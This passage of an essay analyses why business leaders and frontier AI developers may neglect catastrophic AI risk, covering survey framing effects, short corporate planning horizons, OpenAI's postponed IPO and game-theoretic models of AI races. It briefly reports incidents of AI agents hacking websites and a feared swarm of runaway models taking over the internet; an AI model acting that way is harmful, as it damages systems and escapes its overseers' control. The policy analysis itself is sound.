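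Both sets of figures describe the same danger, and anyone who drives every day faces the lifetime risk whichever set they read. But people who considered the lifetime risk favoured seat belts more than people who considered the risk of one trip.

At least some drivers therefore dismiss the small risk of each trip without multiplying it by the number of trips they will take. They behave like the executive who applies the same threshold of worry to every time frame, however long.

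The seat-belt study is limited as evidence about polls because Slovic and his colleagues told people the probabilities, whereas AI Impacts asked people for their own. The study shows that a short time frame can make a known risk feel less serious, while the 2023 survey concerns whether a time frame changes the estimate itself. Either effect could have contributed to Yale's 58%.

Driving is also a repeated risk that people can learn about from other people's accidents. Nobody will learn about extinction that way.

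### Two years, five years and ten

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts and leaders from business, government, universities and elsewhere to rate how severe various global risks would be over the next two years and over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

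The report's respondents are the closest to Yale's audience of any in these studies, since some run companies. But the report isn't an experiment, because everyone rated both windows, and people who see two columns side by side know the answers are supposed to differ. Ranks are also relative, so AI could have climbed 25 places because people expect it to become much more dangerous, or partly because they expect other problems, such as trade wars, to fade.

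Still, the size of the jump suggests that many informed people who would rate AI as a minor risk in a short-term survey would rate it near the top in a longer-term one. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked second over two years and fourth over ten. AI worsens misinformation too, but people can already see that happening, so a short time frame does little to lower its ranking.

Risk estimates for a short period can still be high if harm is defined broadly enough. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%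 for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered. Five kinds stayed above 10% even on the assumption that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is low compared with the others, as one very bad cyberattack might exceed it without threatening anybody's survival.

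### Percentages and "1 in X"

All of these differences are tiny compared with one the Forecasting Research Institute found in 2023. Karger and colleagues, in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", a 750,000-fold difference.

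People who answered in the second form also saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Because the institute changed the scale and added examples at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

Both the response scale and the comparison with lightning could affect estimates. A scale from 0 to 100 invites whole numbers, and 5% is a natural way to say "unlikely". The number of deaths by lightning, which statisticians can count, implies nothing about AI, but a person who has just read about lightning may use it as a comparison and assume that extinction must be rarer.

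Grace, who leads AI Impacts, thinks AI researchers who say 5% do not also mean something far smaller. She argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, which nobody would use to express a minuscule chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest, although they had presumably come across other small risks by then. She also points out that only one study has found the effect.

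The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. The institute's participants, who were ordinary college graduates, seem to have gone from one in millions to 5%, though it is hard to see how. Those who answered in percentages gave the same median as AI researchers did in 2023.

In a similar coincidence within the 2023 survey, the median was also 5% among researchers who had given the subject little or very little thought. AI Impacts reasonably uses this figure to show that a few worried enthusiasts did not produce the headline result. But it also raises the suspicion that educated people answer 5% when asked for the chance of a remote disaster, whether or not they know anything about it.

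Grace's second argument is stronger. In 2024, 26% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 25%, and it isn't plausible that so many of them meant one in a million. The safest conclusion is that many researchers take the risk seriously, but that the exact median isn't very informative.

The executives in Yale's survey had neither a percentage scale nor a list of comparisons. If changing the format can move an estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million, many people have no fixed number in mind until someone asks. An executive might have thought of the risk as a few percent and chosen "ten years" just after hearing a speaker compare AI with nuclear war, or thought of it as science fiction and chosen "never" after an hour on fraud detection and forestry.

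### Does the question presuppose the threat?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually be built, which not every researcher believes. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and wanted funders to pay for research into each risk instead.

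Dietterich is right that one important question assumes high-level machine intelligence will exist. It asked people to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". But the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the answers. The mean for the extremely bad outcomes was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the three versions in the table above, which don't make that assumption. The figure may have been lower because people also had to assign part of the 100% to good outcomes.

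A broader version of his objection is that merely asking about extinction suggests it is a real possibility. This is harder to answer because every version of the question mentions extinction, so comparing them cannot show how large the effect is.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complaining that it invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. He may well be right that vague questions get vague answers, but specifying a cause might have raised the estimates, since the version of the question that named one (loss of control) produced the highest.

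Grace replies to the critics that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a good reason to relax, so it is worth checking even if the individual guesses are unreliable. The surveys at least show that it is false. She also concedes that the surveys have a significant weakness, because their questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. The probability that researchers assign to extinction alone may be a good deal lower.

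The objection also applies to Yale's poll, because Sonnenfeld's question prompted executives to think about AI destroying humanity, at an event where the danger was on the programme. If such questions make people more alarmed, the 42% is too high and the executives were less worried than they appeared.

### Asking openly what worries people

Surveys can avoid suggesting an answer by letting respondents write their own. A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers worldwide this way in June and July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the answers and sorted them into categories.

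Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or aligned with human values. More people mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), but no single worry dominated. In the same survey, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks.

O'Donovan and his co-authors consider the AI Impacts survey badly framed. In their view, asking researchers for a probability, as if they were experts who could predict the future, hides both the uncertainty and the variety of opinion among them. They conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology.

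The 3% is the share of people for whom extinction is the *greatest* worry, so it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A person can think extinction has a 5% chance of happening and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now.

The AI Impacts survey of late 2024 shows the same thing. Respondents also rated how much concern each scenario on a list deserved over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 83% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. 51% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. The share of AI researchers who seem worried about an extreme outcome is therefore 3%, 46% or 51%, depending on the question.

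The two samples differ, and both are far from complete. University College London emailed 99,516 preprint authors. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this matches the number who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses in the analysis are about 4% of those invited. AI Impacts paid its respondents and had response rates of 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Dietterich's refusal shows how such a survey can miss sceptics. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of this kind may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, so the direction of the bias is unclear. In any case, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 3% and 51%.

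Executives asked an open question would probably mention extinction even less often than the researchers did, because customers, regulators and competitors are more immediate concerns. Failing to mention it would not mean they think the risk is zero. But their answers may be a better guide than a probability estimate to what they will spend time on, because they show what comes to mind unprompted.

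### An experiment for a live audience

Researchers filling in a survey could type any number and spent about a quarter of an hour on the questions, while chief executives at an online summit chose from three answers just after hearing other people's opinions. Expertise may not be the most important difference between the two groups, since Dreksler and her co-authors found that researchers and the public gave much the same forecasts.

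Who answers a question can affect the result more than how it is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a public event at Harvard University, who were asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event began was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. The organisers had also offered ranges instead of a blank space, added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development, and asked the question more than two years later. The effects of these differences can't be separated, but the 34-point gap is about seven times the largest that AI Impacts produced by changing the wording of its extinction question.

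Yale's guests had also chosen to attend an event about AI, and most of them answered "never", so interest in the subject evidently doesn't make every audience more alarmed.

Sonnenfeld could quite easily test how the time window affects executives' answers. He could ask a random half of his audience about the next ten years and the other half the same question about the rest of the century. If nearly as many people said "no" to the long window as to the short one, the missing dates in the 2023 poll would matter little. If far fewer did, timing probably explains much of the 58%.

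One summit would not be enough, because with 119 respondents split into two groups, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points could be due to chance. Four summits of the same size would lower that threshold to about 9 points, if different people answered each time.

Because each executive would see only one version of the question, the result would describe the group rather than any individual. To find out whether a particular chief executive is calm about the next ten years but worried about the century, a pollster would have to ask her both questions. She would then see the purpose of the comparison and might adjust her second answer to fit the first.

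## Short planning horizons

An executive may expect an AI catastrophe and still do little about it, because it lies beyond the years that her job makes her think about. A *planning horizon* is how far ahead a decision-maker counts consequences, and critics of big companies have long complained that theirs are too short. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Boards and investors judge executives on results over the next few months or years.
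2. Executives therefore give distant losses little weight in their decisions.
3. An AI catastrophe, if it comes, is distant.
4. So executives give it little weight.

A short planning horizon could reduce the weight executives give to a future catastrophe without changing how likely they think it is. This could explain why an executive who expects a catastrophe in 2045 does nothing about it, but not why 58% of Yale's respondents said "never", unless some of them meant something like "not while I'm in charge".

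Economists have fairly good evidence that executives give up later gains for earlier ones. Whether an AI catastrophe is distant is a separate question, and some leaders of frontier developers now talk as if it isn't far off.

### Quarterly targets

Companies listed on American stock exchanges report their profits every three months, and analysts publish forecasts of those profits. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, about what they would do to meet the forecasts.

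One question described a project worth doing, which would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%. Executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average if the company could still match the analysts' forecast, but at 59% if the project meant missing it by ten cents a share. At technology companies, the chance of going ahead despite the miss was about 51%.

If a quarter's profits looked likely to fall short, 80% of the executives surveyed said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Some 78% would sacrifice some of the company's value to keep profits smooth from one quarter to the next.

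Fear for their careers seemed to matter more to executives than bonuses. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." More than three-quarters of the executives agreed that concern for their reputation helped explain the wish to hit targets, while only 40% said the same of employees' bonuses.

Only about one in ten of the people approached took part, and what executives say in a survey may not match what they do. But few people would falsely admit to sacrificing their company's value, so the survey may well understate the problem. A more important limit is that most executives would make only small sacrifices. Of all the executives, 52% would make a small one, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. Postponing some maintenance to gain a few cents a share is far less serious than ignoring a risk of human extinction.

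### Why rational investors don't prevent it

*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out a standard objection to explanations like this. The share price rises as soon as investors recognise the value of a long-term investment, even before it pays off, so a shareholder who plans to sell next month still gains from it. A chief executive who cares about the share price should therefore think long term.

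*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows how managers can sacrifice long-term profits even when investors are perfectly rational. In the paper's model, investors can't see everything a company does, so they use this year's profits to predict later ones. Managers can raise this year's profits by skipping investments that outsiders can't see, such as extra attention to clients, even though those investments would earn more later. Investors know that managers do this and discount the reported profits accordingly.

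Managers keep inflating profits despite the markdown, because a manager who reported honest profits would get the same markdown as everybody else, and her company would look worse than it is. Investors aren't fooled, but the company still gives up good investments. Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and all end up worse off.

In theory, the effect can be large. Suppose an extra dollar of profit this year leads investors to expect 50 cents more in every later year. At a discount rate of 10%, those expected profits add $5 to the company's market value today. For each extra dollar of profit attributable to her shares, a manager who is about to sell 5% of them gains another 25 cents from that rise. With these invented figures, Stein's formula implies that she will reject a hidden investment unless it returns about 45% within a year,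 even though any return above 10% would benefit her shareholders.

Which investments an executive cuts depends on what outsiders can see. Stein expected spending on plant and equipment to suffer least, because it appears clearly in the accounts, and spending that blends into ordinary running costs to suffer most. Investors can see a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether a company tested a model for six weeks or two, and longer testing may look to them like slow work. So a frontier developer could spend lavishly on computing for the 2030s and skimp on safety in the same quarter. This extrapolates from Stein's model, which long predates such companies.

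His model also implies that start-ups face less of this pressure, because investors can learn little about a young company's future from its current profits. Companies that must keep selling new shares face more. OpenAI and Anthropic are young and also need a lot of capital, so the first effect would reduce the pressure on them and the second would increase it. Their investors may judge them by new products and revenue rather than profits, which would put pressure on them to release products sooner.

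Economists disagree about whether investor pressure is harmful. Michael Jensen, whom Stein was answering, argued that it stops managers from wasting money on projects that only they want. He cited a study in which share prices rose when companies outside the oil industry announced more investment. Stein replied that if managers pursue only exceptional projects, investors will be pleased to hear of one. The rise in share prices therefore fits both views.

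### Vesting dates

Boards pay chief executives partly in shares and options that *vest*, meaning that the executive can't sell the shares or use the options until a set date. Most grants take three to five years to vest fully. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses these dates to test whether chief executives cut investment when they are about to be able to sell shares. Boards usually set the dates years ahead, so a change in the company's prospects is unlikely to explain a link between vesting and investment.

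They found that when the amount of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, growth in spending on research and equipment was lower by 0.2% of the company's total assets, at an annual rate. That is 11% of the average company's ratio of investment to assets. Chief executives also sold about $140,000 more of their shares in the same quarter. Their companies were more likely to issue optimistic profit forecasts, and the sales clustered just after those forecasts came out.

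The cuts may not have been mistakes. Chief executives might have been dropping wasteful projects, or boards might have timed the vesting for periods when they expected fewer good opportunities. Edmans and colleagues repeated the analysis using only grants at least two years old, whose vesting boards were less able to time, and got similar results. They also found no improvement in other costs, which a general drive for efficiency would probably have produced. But they could measure only how much companies invested, not whether the lost projects were worthwhile.

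For AI, the three to five years matter more than the 0.2%. A chief executive who receives shares today can typically sell all of them by about 2031, so if a catastrophe destroys the company in 2036, she may have already sold them.

### What a loss in year ten counts for

Companies judge projects against a *hurdle rate*, the minimum yearly return they require before investing. They also use this rate to discount future gains and losses. At 12%, a dollar lost a year from now counts as 89 cents today (1/1.12), and a dollar lost in ten years counts as 32 cents (1/1.12¹⁰).

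A discount rate of 12% is realistic. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed the chief executives of Fortune 1000 companies in the 1990s and found an average rate of 12.2%. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites their survey as evidence that companies pass up profitable investments.

Many chief executives also leave within ten years. *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo et al., 2026) cites data from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart showing that 11% of chief executives were replaced in 2025. If 11% leave every year, a chief executive has a 31% chance (0.89¹⁰) of still being in post after ten years. That rate implies an average stay of about nine years, close to the 8.5 years that the departing executives had served.

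Multiplying the two factors gives the weight an executive places on a loss if she uses her company's hurdle rate and cares only about what happens while she is in charge.

| When the loss comes | Weight at a 12% hurdle rate | Chance she is still in post | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 80% | 79% | 63% |
| Year 5 | 57% | 56% | 32% |
| Year 10 | 32% | 31% | 10% |
| Year 25 | 6% | 5% | 0.3% |

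A danger that an executive expects in year 25 would barely affect a calculation like this. Yale's poll had no suitable answer for executives with that view.

Hurdle rates may be high for reasons other than impatience. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) compared hurdle rates with the cost of capital, using about 7,000 figures that 3,000 companies had mentioned in calls with analysts. On average, hurdle rates were three percentage points higher. In the United States, the gap grew from three points in 2002 to five in 2020. They attribute this growth partly to habit, because the cost of capital fell but most companies change their hurdle rates less than once in five years. Weak competition and greater risk also contributed.

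Slides for *Sticky Discount Rates* quote an example from Intuit, a software company, which in 2014 required a 15% return on investments although its capital cost about 9 or 9.5%. At 15%, a loss in year ten is counted at 25% of its size, compared with roughly 41% at Intuit's cost of capital. The higher rate reduces the weight of the loss considerably, but discounting at the cost of capital would still remove more than half of it.

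Probably no chief executive has applied a 12% discount rate to human extinction, but the calculation is still a fair test of whether ordinary corporate habits could lead a company to ignore a catastrophe. They mostly couldn't. Suppose a frontier developer is worth $1 trillion and its leader sees a 5% chance that AI destroys the company, and everyone else, in year ten. The expected loss to the company alone is $50 billion. If she values losses in year ten at only 10% of their full amount, that is still $5 billion, so a safety measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $500 million to her. She might reasonably spend less on safety than someone with a longer horizon, but she would still have reason to spend something.

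The head of a company that uses AI but doesn't develop it can hardly affect the risk of catastrophe, so he will spend nothing on reducing it whether he gives future harm a weight of 10% or 100%. He may have a short planning horizon, but it isn't needed to explain why he spends nothing.

### Extinction after retirement

Leaving a job protects an executive from some kinds of loss. If a model released in 2027 helps someone attack a power grid in 2036, the chief executive who approved it may have left and sold her shares by then, and her successor will have to answer for it. She may also be rich enough to avoid the worst of the blackout. For harms like these, it makes sense to multiply her expected personal loss by the chance that she is still in the job when they happen.

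It makes no sense for extinction, which would kill her whether or not she still ran the company. New chief executives were 54 on average in 2025, according to Kreacic and colleagues, and most people of that age can expect to live well past 64. If she values her own life, or her children's, the 31% doesn't belong in the calculation. The hurdle rate also seems out of place. A company discounts future money because it could invest money elsewhere in the meantime, but she can't invest ten years of her life to gain more years later.

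Short planning horizons therefore better explain why executives neglect catastrophes that humanity would survive than why they neglect extinction. This makes them a weaker explanation for the results of Yale's poll, which asked about the destruction of humanity.

An executive might still fail to connect her work with her own survival, because the company forms and deadlines that guide her decisions don't address whether she will be alive in 2036. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns inattention rather than how much she cares, and the research on quarterly targets and vesting doesn't test it.

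### Companies that do look ahead

Many executives plan mostly for the near future. Kreacic and colleagues surveyed 415 chief executives in early 2026 for the Oliver Wyman Forum and the New York Stock Exchange. The executives spent half of their planning time on the next twelve months, up from 43% a year earlier. Leaders in technology, media and telecoms spent 16% of their planning time on horizons of five years or more, the least of any industry, compared with 27% for energy executives.

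The time people spend planning is an imperfect measure of what they care about, because next year has more details to settle than 2036. Most of the technology companies in such a survey are also users of AI rather than developers, so the 16% is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some industries invest for the very long term. Drug companies pay for research that may take a decade or more to produce a medicine, and investors have backed biotechnology start-ups with no profits. Jensen used Genentech as an example, but Stein thought it showed only that investors care little about a young company's current profits. Frontier developers build data centres and train models that lose money now in the hope of large profits later.

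The hurdle rate discounts later profits as much as later losses. If a catastrophe in year ten counts for 32% of its size, so does a profit in year ten. A leader who tells investors that AI will transform the economy in the 2030s is asking them to look that far ahead, so she can't consistently say that the 2030s are too distant to worry about.

Share prices might lead an executive to give distant profits more weight than distant extinction. Investors who expect big profits in 2036 will pay more for the shares now, so she benefits at once. Investors who expect extinction in 2036 have no good way to profit from being right, because nobody would be left to collect. The share price may therefore rise early on expected profits without falling early on expected extinction. If so, she neglects extinction because investors have no good way to trade on it, and a longer planning horizon wouldn't help.

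Founders with voting control are another exception. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004 and controls a majority of its votes, so he can't be fired for disappointing analysts, and a turnover rate of 11% a year is a poor guide to how long he will stay. If short horizons were the main reason executives neglect AI risk, he should be among those who neglect it least. But one case is weak evidence, and he may think the risk is low.

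### When the danger is near

The argument depends on the danger being distant. In September 2026 Altman said it would be unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). He didn't say he believed the chance was 10%. The end of the decade was then only about four years away. At a 12% hurdle rate, a loss in year four keeps 64% of its weight, or 40% if the executive also ignores everything after she leaves.

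Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on an American opinion poll. That would be a catastrophe short of extinction, and it falls within the period to which chief executives already give half of their planning time.

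A leader who holds views like these and neglects the risk must have some other reason. Stein's mechanism might still have some effect. The manager in the example above, who demanded a 45% return from hidden investments, would give little weight to anything four years away. But most executives in the survey by Graham and colleagues were willing to make only small sacrifices, so pressure that strong is probably unusual.

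Distance remains a good explanation for executives who expect powerful AI around 2050.

### OpenAI's postponed flotation

In September 2026 Altman seemed to give a direct example of a frontier developer putting safety ahead of its investors. OpenAI had been preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Altman told Fortune that the offering would not happen in 2026 and that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. He also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

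The earlier history makes safety look less decisive:

- On June 8 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. It had not decided on timing, and said that some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company.
- Later in June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. A major consideration, according to Ma, was the IPO of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled.
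- In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though it might list sooner if business went well. She said that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility.

OpenAI was already planning to list in 2027 a month before Altman gave safety as the reason. In September he gave up the chance to list early, in a volatile market, when the company had plenty of cash. Safety may have been a sincere reason, and it had become more pressing that summer after a string of incidents in which AI agents hacked websites. But the delay would have made commercial sense anyway, so it shows little about how much money OpenAI would give up for safety.

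It is better evidence of what Altman thinks public shareholders would do. He told Fortune that OpenAI must be free to make choices that don't clearly benefit the company or its investors, and that this is partly why it has a complicated structure combining a non-profit with a business. A leader who expected investors to reward caution would need that freedom less. His remark fits Stein's account, in which a company is under strong pressure not to look less profitable than its rivals, even for a good reason.

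Anthropic, by contrast, still planned in mid-September to start marketing its IPO as early as mid-October, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount*, even though its leader, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Either Amodei thinks Anthropic can resist pressure from public shareholders, or he considers the money worth the pressure.

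Staying private may not protect OpenAI much. The investors who put in $122 billion also want a return, and an IPO planned for 2027 gives the company a reason to look impressive before then. Graham and colleagues also had answers from 46 private companies, which had different reasons from listed ones for hitting profit targets. Only 39% said it helped their share price, compared with 82% of listed companies, while 70% said it helped them keep to the terms of their loans, compared with 27%. Yet 86% of the private companies would give up some value for smoother profits, at least as large a share as the 78% among listed ones. One private company's finance chief explained that uneven profits might make the bank nervous.

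## Competitive pressure

A chief executive with patient investors and plans for the 2040s may still take a risk she would rather avoid, because a rival could take the market if she held back. Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why companies that would all prefer to slow down can't do so.

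Competition could explain it even if every leader judges the danger correctly and cares about the distant future.

### A game with two companies

To illustrate competitive pressure with made-up numbers, suppose two frontier developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, for an expected value of 50. A fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time, but each fast developer adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize.

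| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 50 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| **Company is fast** | 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 | 0.90 × 50 = 45 |

Each company expects 35.5 more from going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and expect 45 each, although they would expect 50 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in Stein's account of managers who inflate their profits.

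The calculation so far assumes that a company loses only the prize in a disaster. If the company also counts a further loss of L, going fast lowers its expected payoff by an extra 0.05 × L. Racing becomes the worse choice when this reduction exceeds 35.5, which happens when L is more than 710, or about seven times the prize.

A company that considers only money will rarely value its loss from a disaster at more than seven times the prize, because it can't lose more than it owns, and most of the harm would fall on outsiders, whose losses it doesn't count. But its leader would die in an extinction, and she may well value her life and her children's lives at more than that. The game therefore explains why a company would risk its own ruin better than why a person would risk killing everyone she knows.

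The threshold also depends on how much speed improves a company's chance of winning. If a fast company beats a careful one only 60% of the time, the gain from going fast falls from 35.5 to 7, and racing is no longer worthwhile once the loss exceeds 140.

### Who chooses to race

If the loss from a disaster is fixed at 1,000 but companies disagree about the risk, a company will race only if it believes each racer adds less than about 3.7 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A company that believes each racer adds 5 points will hold back, because it expects more from care than from speed whether its rival is careful (50 against 35.5) or fast (−40.5 against −55). A company that believes each racer adds only 2 points will race, because it expects more from speed than from care whether its rival is careful (68.2 against 50) or fast (8 against −10.2).

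If one company of each kind enters the market, the one with the lower risk estimate will race and, barring disaster, win 90% of the time. The leading developer will then probably be run by someone who thinks the risk is low, even if competitive pressure hasn't changed anyone's beliefs. Such pressure could also change beliefs, but that would be a separate effect.

Something similar can happen without any prize. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) imagines several people who want only the common good and can each take some drastic step alone. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for everyone, because one person who underestimates the harm is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid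 too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

For example, suppose each racer adds 5 points of risk, but each company has a 20% chance of estimating the added risk at less than 3.7 and therefore racing. With one company, the chance that somebody races is 20%. With five it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and with ten it is 89%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to AI and cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes could never have afforded a frontier model, which means far fewer than 72 companies can choose whether to race.

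The calculation assumes that companies make independent mistakes. Leaders who read the same research and hire from the same laboratories probably make similar ones, which weakens the effect. The selection also doesn't prove that the racers are wrong. If each racer really adds 2 points, they have judged correctly and the cautious company has given up the market for nothing. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their remedy of having individuals conform more to the group.

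A bigger difficulty is that several leaders of frontier developers don't sound optimistic. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and Amodei has repeatedly warned of disaster.

Executives may be optimistic only about their own companies. Suppose a leader thinks that her rival's speed adds 25 points of risk and that hers would add 2. Against that rival, she expects a payoff of −233.5 from going fast and −242.5 from being careful, so she races even though she puts the chance of disaster above one in four. Felstead (2026) observed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each developer might believe it is more careful than its competitors, which can't be true of all of them, and conclude that it should keep going.

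### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

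A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity* toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team weighs a better chance of winning against extra risk. Reducing its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The reduction also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which amounts to ε/n for n equal teams. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

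The paper also solves the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, but they usually lose. Adding teams can then reduce the danger, provided capability matters a lot to winning, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

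With five teams and no information, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

An enmity of 1 is hard to believe if the disaster is extinction, because few executives would consider losing to Google as bad as dying. In the two-company game, racing stops being worthwhile at a loss of 710, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.12. With five teams and that enmity, the disaster risk falls to zero if no team knows any team's capabilities, but it is still about 14% if they all know every team's capabilities. So two closely matched leaders might cut corners on safety even if they don't dislike each other much.

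### Models in which companies respond to each other

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, while real developers watch each other and can change course. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that each decide when to stop for good. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other stops, so they face a coordination problem.

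If the companies can see each other stop immediately, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that stopping will persuade the other to stop too. If they learn of a stop slowly enough, both can keep racing until disaster. A company that strongly suspects its rival will never stop has no reason to stop first. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can backfire for a while, because each company waits for proof that the other has stopped first.

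Knowing whether a rival has stopped makes restraint possible, even though knowing how capable the rival is makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A verifier could in principle confirm that each company had stopped without revealing how good its models were.

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models companies that can pause and resume while safety research advances steadily. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can be stable, and when it is high, only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their newest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices. By this reasoning, self-interested leaders who were convinced of a grave danger and could see what their rivals were doing would slow down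 without a government telling them to. That they keep racing suggests they either think the danger is moderate or can't see enough of what their rivals are doing.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three developers, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same pace, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

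In the model, companies moving at racing speed would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 points if they delayed one more month. If their only reasons to refuse were impatience and the fact that each bears only part of the danger, they would refuse a month of delay only if it saved less than 0.75 points. They refuse the larger reduction because they also want to win.

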